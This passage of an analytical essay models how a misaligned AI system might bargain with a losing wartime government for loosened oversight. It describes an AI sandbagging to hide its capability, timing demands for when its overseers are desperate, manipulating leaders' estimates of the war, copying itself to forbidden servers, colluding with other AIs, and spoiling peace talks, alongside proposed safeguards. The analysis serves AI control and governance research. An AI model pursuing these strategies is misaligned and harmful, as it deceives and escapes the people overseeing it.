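| 50 points promised after victory | 15 | 47.5 | 15 from South, 47.5 from North |
| Access now, which would later cost a victorious government 50 points | 15 | 47.5 | Up to 50 from either |

The last figure assumes that the system gains what the government loses and keeps its access even if South falls. If North bombed South's data centers first, most of that value would disappear, unless the system had already copied itself elsewhere. The small loss to South also includes only what its leaders count, and its people would have to live with a freed AI system after a defeat too. Still, loosening oversight is the one concession that a losing government can make with less loss to itself than its enemy would bear, and a concession cap exists to prevent it.

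### Why the system should doubt South's word

The system might first wonder whether the offer is real. People control so much of what AI systems see and remember that it is hard to negotiate credibly with them, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out. Developers also invent high-stakes situations to test whether a model will misbehave, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* compares the effect to the boy who cried wolf. A message from a collapsing government offering freedom in return for help would look much like one of these tests.

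Even if the offer is real, South may not keep its promise. Once it had won, it would no longer need the AI's help, and an AI system cannot sue. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that people may be slow to defend an AI's property, because they would not expect to lose their own next. The officials who made the promise may also be gone. A comment posted with *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that AI companies cannot guarantee how anyone will treat their models in the long term. A government that may fall next month is even less able to guarantee this than a company.

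South has to offer more if the system doubts its promises. If the system thinks there is an even chance that a victorious South would keep its word, the promise of 50 points is worth 7.5 to it instead of 15, and South would have to promise all 100 to make up the difference. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* says that a larger offer can compensate for low credibility, but notes that an implausibly large one is hard to believe.

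Its own proposal is a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until the world had settled down and investigators had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. That might suit a company with years to spare, but it suits a besieged government badly, because North could seize the foundation and few AI systems would wait for a verdict from a state that might not exist by then. The taxonomy recommends short-term payouts that the AI can verify and people cannot take back. This advice is meant for systems that cannot yet seize power, and the taxonomy warns that the riskiest payouts are those that an AI can spend freely and that give it lasting influence, which are the ones a power-seeking system would want most.

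The features that make a payment safe for people also make it less attractive to an untrusted AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends letting AI systems hold assets through a new type of legal company, partly because authorities could monitor and confiscate those assets. For the same reason, an untrusted AI would value them less than autonomy, network access or an end to monitoring, which it could use immediately to make itself harder to control.

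This assumes that AI systems bargain over payment, and there is little evidence that they do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, to see whether it would then stop deceiving them. In one version they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objection to Fish. The model responded to being heard, and there is no sign that it was bargaining for more money.

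### How one concession leads to the next

A government that gives an AI more autonomy in exchange for its help has less to bargain with the next time. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein treats a dispute over whether people can turn an AI off as a dispute over power itself, so any settlement changes what each side can demand afterward. Compromise is unusually difficult because even a small concession shifts the balance of power a little.

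*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a way to see how far this can go. In its model, an AI that cares nothing about people will accept a bargain that leaves them at least as well off as before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

Here x is the share of resources that people need for this, θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them, and γ is the fraction they could destroy if talks failed. Say South needs a share of 0.4, the AI could produce 70 percent of its output alone, and South could destroy 20 percent. South's leverage is (1 − θ) + γ = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is enough to make a tolerable bargain possible. If South lets the AI run its own power supply and gives up the off switch, its leverage might fall to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it needs.

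South may also be unable to punish small breaches. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a misaligned AI steals from people only when punishing it would hurt them more than the theft. If South lost 5 points when the system copied itself to a forbidden server, but would lose 20 by shutting it down for a week during an enemy offensive, South would probably leave the breach unpunished. The system could learn from this how much it could get away with, and that limit would rise whenever South was in trouble at the front.

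### Waiting for the crisis, or creating one

If South would lose 50 points from a concession only if it won, its leaders expect to lose 25 points by agreeing to it when they have an even chance of winning, and 5 when they have one chance in ten. A patient AI system therefore has a reason to hold back its best work until South is desperate.

Waiting is risky, though. The system might be able to get a concession worth 20 points today or 30 next month. If South has a 20 percent chance of collapsing in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, so the system should wait. At a 40 percent chance, waiting is worth only 18, so it should settle today. Redwood Research also argues that early misaligned systems should expect more capable models to replace them, which gives them a reason to settle soon. In a long war, South's developers might install a new model at any time. A system that expects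 this might ask for a modest concession in the first month, when nobody is looking for a crisis bargain.

An AI bargaining with a losing side might get concessions sooner by making defeat look closer than it is. Armies use AI systems to sort intelligence, so a system might influence leaders' estimates of their chances, which affect how much they will concede. If South had a 40 percent chance of winning but its leaders believed it was 10 percent, a concession that would lose them 50 points after victory would look like an expected loss of 5 points instead of 20. Goldstein expects AI systems and people to bluff about their strength, and thinks the bluffs could work unusually well because nobody knows how to measure an AI's chances in a war. He is writing about a war between AI and humanity, but a system that offers one human faction help in exchange for concessions would have a similar motive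 to bluff.

It could also do its work badly on purpose. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models evaluators who would halt a system if they knew it was highly capable. When such systems are not too common, they all hide their ability as long as hiding costs them less than

(1 − η)V,

where η is the chance that evaluators notice and V is what the system gains by continuing. If V is 10 and evaluators catch 40 percent of concealment, hiding pays at any cost below 6. This holds for systems with good aims too, if they value continuing, so a government that caught its system underperforming could not conclude that it was hostile. In a war, the system might want inspectors to think it was weak and generals to think that a little more access would make it strong.

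Nobody is known to have caught a military AI system doing any of this. South could protect itself by having some analysts estimate how the war is going without the system's help. They would be slower than the system, and a cabinet that wanted to take the deal might prefer the gloomier estimate.

### Why the bargain might never happen

A losing side may have little to offer an AI. If North has destroyed South's power stations and most of its chips, the system might do better to betray South and ask North for a reward. Redwood Research compares a misaligned AI choosing between people and a later, stronger AI to a traitor in a besieged city, and notes that conquerors have not always rewarded traitors. South's losses greatly weaken its bargaining position if the system wants hardware, but they matter less if the system wants fewer restrictions, because a government with one working data center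 can still remove the monitoring and connect the system to the outside world.

South's leaders may also fear the system more than they fear North. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that time pressure and staff shortages could lead armies to give AI systems riskier access, but also that war could make leaders warier of unpredictable systems, since an error at the front can be disastrous. They call this the most speculative part of their work and do not say which effect is larger. That probably depends on what defeat would mean, since a government that expects to die if it loses has much less reason to be wary than one that expects to survive.

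The option of surrender also limits what the system can demand. If North offered terms worth 20 points to South, a deal with the system would have to leave South with more than that. If the system's help gave South a 30 percent chance of victory, the system could ask for no more than a third of the prize. If the terms were worth 30, South would have no reason to give the system anything. North could offer such terms without losing by it, since it would keep 70 points, as much as it could expect from fighting a South that had the system's help. But North would probably refuse while it thought the system would stay out of the war, because it could then expect 90. Successful talks would end the system's chance of a deal with South, so it would have a motive to spoil them.

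If each side had its own AI system, neither system could as easily threaten to switch sides, which should keep bids lower. South's system could still demand access in return for matching North's. The two systems might also make deals with each other. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, argues that advanced AI systems may be able to make credible commitments that people cannot. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* goes further, arguing that systems with different goals would join forces rather than let people play them off against each other. That seems too confident for a war in which one system's side is about to lose. The weaker system would have little to offer in such an alliance, and might gain more by exposing its rival's plans to people who could reward it.

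An AI system with sound goals would exploit none of this. It would tell South the true odds and turn down power it did not need. But South cannot verify the system's goals. A power-seeking system might turn down small concessions to win enough trust to be offered a larger one, so refusing them is only weak evidence of good intentions.

Finally, the system may not bargain at all. The taxonomy describes AI systems whose goals change with the task or the prompt, and Transformer asks whether a deal with one copy of a model would bind the others. Such a system would not plan to exploit a defeat. Officials could still loosen its oversight to get faster results, so any limit has to restrain people even when no AI is pressing them to break it.

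### Terms for losers, and for their leaders

A leader who gambles because defeat would ruin them may need an offer separate from the one made to their country. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* lists differences between leaders' interests and their state's as one cause of war.

North could make safe exile for South's president conditional on keeping the AI system under oversight. In the earlier example, this condition cuts the value of gambling on freeing the system from 2.85 to 1.5, while caution is still worth 3.35. The president then has something to lose until the last day. The condition does little to prevent a small, secret loosening of oversight that inspectors would miss.

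The president must also believe that North will keep its word after South has disarmed. A third country's agreement, already made, to take the president in would be more convincing than a promise of amnesty. Promises about the country's future may be harder to believe if North has powerful AI agents. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that agents willing to break the law would make it harder for rival states to commit to how they will act once they have very advanced AI. South might reasonably ask what would stop a victorious North from using such agents to get around the peace treaty.

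Safe exile is morally troubling if the leader ordered atrocities, and the victims may never accept it. It could also encourage reckless leaders to start wars. Worst, it would reward anyone who threatened to free an AI system to get better terms. North could reduce that danger by announcing the offer before the war, on the same terms for every leader, so that a threat could not improve it. North would find it hard to keep to those terms when a desperate president was actually able to free the system.

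### Leaving the last day open

Where a known last round threatens the cap, negotiators could leave the end date open, but they usually have to set one because armies need to know when to stop shooting and families want to know when soldiers will come home. An open date could also prolong the killing, and a government that wanted to fight on could use it as an excuse.

Keeping something at stake after the date is more practical. With the payoffs used for the five-month war, a side gains 2 points by breaking the cap in the last month. If each government expected reconstruction money worth more than 2 points in month six, and would lose it if inspectors found a breach, neither would gain by cheating in month five. Unlike the refundable deposits that Salizzoni and colleagues propose, this would not require a losing side to hand over money it needed for the war. But donors would have to stop the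 payments if inspectors found a breach, even if ordinary people suffered.

AI systems can have last rounds too. If South announced that it would replace its system on June 1, the system would have less to lose by misbehaving in May. Developers could keep the date secret, or promise to store the old system and reward it later for good conduct. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* suggests that the reward might help because it raises the value of the system's best compliant option and may also strengthen whatever motive it already has to cooperate. But the system would have to believe that South will keep its promise, which is harder when South may soon cease to exist.

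### Outsiders who can come back

Outside powers could make elimination less final by promising to restore South if it is defeated. Goldstein proposes a related guarantee that the international community will intervene if AI systems start a revolution in a weak state. A coalition could combine the two by promising to restore South's independence unless its government freed its AI system.

The coalition would need to know what had happened, which Kempkey and colleagues say could be hard in a war zone. Outsiders may lack reliable information about a rogue system, or be unable to show that an AI caused the damage. Even if they can, it may be that nobody has the undisputed authority, physical access or security needed to inspect the system or shut it down. Satellite images could show a data center, but not whether monitoring inside it had been loosened.

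Guarantors also have to be willing to fight, and a promise to do so after South has lost is demanding to keep and easy to doubt. If South believes the promise, it may take more risks with its army. A powerful neighbor could also invent an AI emergency as an excuse to invade. Requiring several states with different interests to agree that an emergency existed would make this abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real one.

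### Limits that do not depend on the enemy

Each of these remedies works only if the government cares about a later reward or punishment. To hold when it doesn't, a limit has to prevent the losing side from loosening oversight even if it wants to.

South could split the authority by requiring three officials from different institutions to agree before anyone expanded the system's access, while letting any one of them shut it down. If each independently had an even chance of giving in to pressure, all three would give in one time in eight. But their choices would not be independent, because they would all be living through the same defeat and reading the same reports. The officials should therefore include some who expect to have a life after the war, like the subordinates who obstructed Hitler's demolition order, and some who get their information from outside the system.

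A president could dismiss reluctant officials, so the lock should be technical as well as legal, and replacement officials should gain their authority only after a delay. These limits have military drawbacks. The system might be able to stop an attack if it had more access, and an enemy could paralyze it by killing an official or tricking one into shutting it down. But splitting authority also protects against a danger from within the country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could seize power with AI systems loyal only to a few leaders, or with exclusive access to powerful ones. A losing president with sole control of such a system might use it against generals who wanted to surrender.

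Monitoring matters as much as permission. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* considers competing versions of an AI, some of which leave resources to people while others keep everything and grow faster. The greedy versions spread if

σq < x,

where q is the chance that monitors detect one, σ is the fraction of its resources they then remove, and x is the share that well-behaved versions leave to people. With a share of 0.2, a detection rate of 50 percent and a penalty of 60 percent, the expected penalty is 0.30 and the greedy versions die out. If the war took away enough inspectors to cut detection to 30 percent, it would be 0.18 and they would spread. Using other copies of the AI as monitors would save staff, but each copy that turned greedy would weaken detection further. With the peacetime numbers, the greedy versions would take over once they made up more than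 a third of the population. People or a different kind of AI should do at least some of the monitoring, even though they will be slower.

The most ambitious limit is to put the system in a third party's custody. A neutral state or group of states could run it on computers that neither army could reach, and sell both sides the same restricted services. South could not then free the system, however desperate it was. The same model also suggests why joint control would limit what the AI could get in return for its help, since a coalition that controls what the AI needs does not have to compete as separate suppliers do. North and South would form such a coalition by giving up the ability to make separate offers.

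The custodian could reward the system for reporting secret offers from either government, but would have to design the reward carefully. Transformer notes that rewarding an AI for evidence of its own scheming might teach it to scheme and save the evidence. Similarly, a system rewarded for each forbidden offer it reports might encourage officials to make them.

Custody would require both armies to send military secrets to foreign computers, lose some speed and depend on cables that the enemy could cut. It would fail if either side kept a hidden copy of the system or could download a comparable one. The custodian would also gain leverage over both governments, which it could use to favor one of them or trade away in its own bargain with the system. A group of states with opposed interests would be a safer custodian than a single state, and independent inspectors should watch the custodian too.

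North and South would have to agree to all this before either was losing, because a government in danger will not hand over its best weapon and the side that is ahead has little reason to share one. Commitments from the AI itself would also have to be secured early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* advises people to set binding terms while they can still halt the AI's development, because later they would be negotiating with a stronger system that might find a way around the enforcement.
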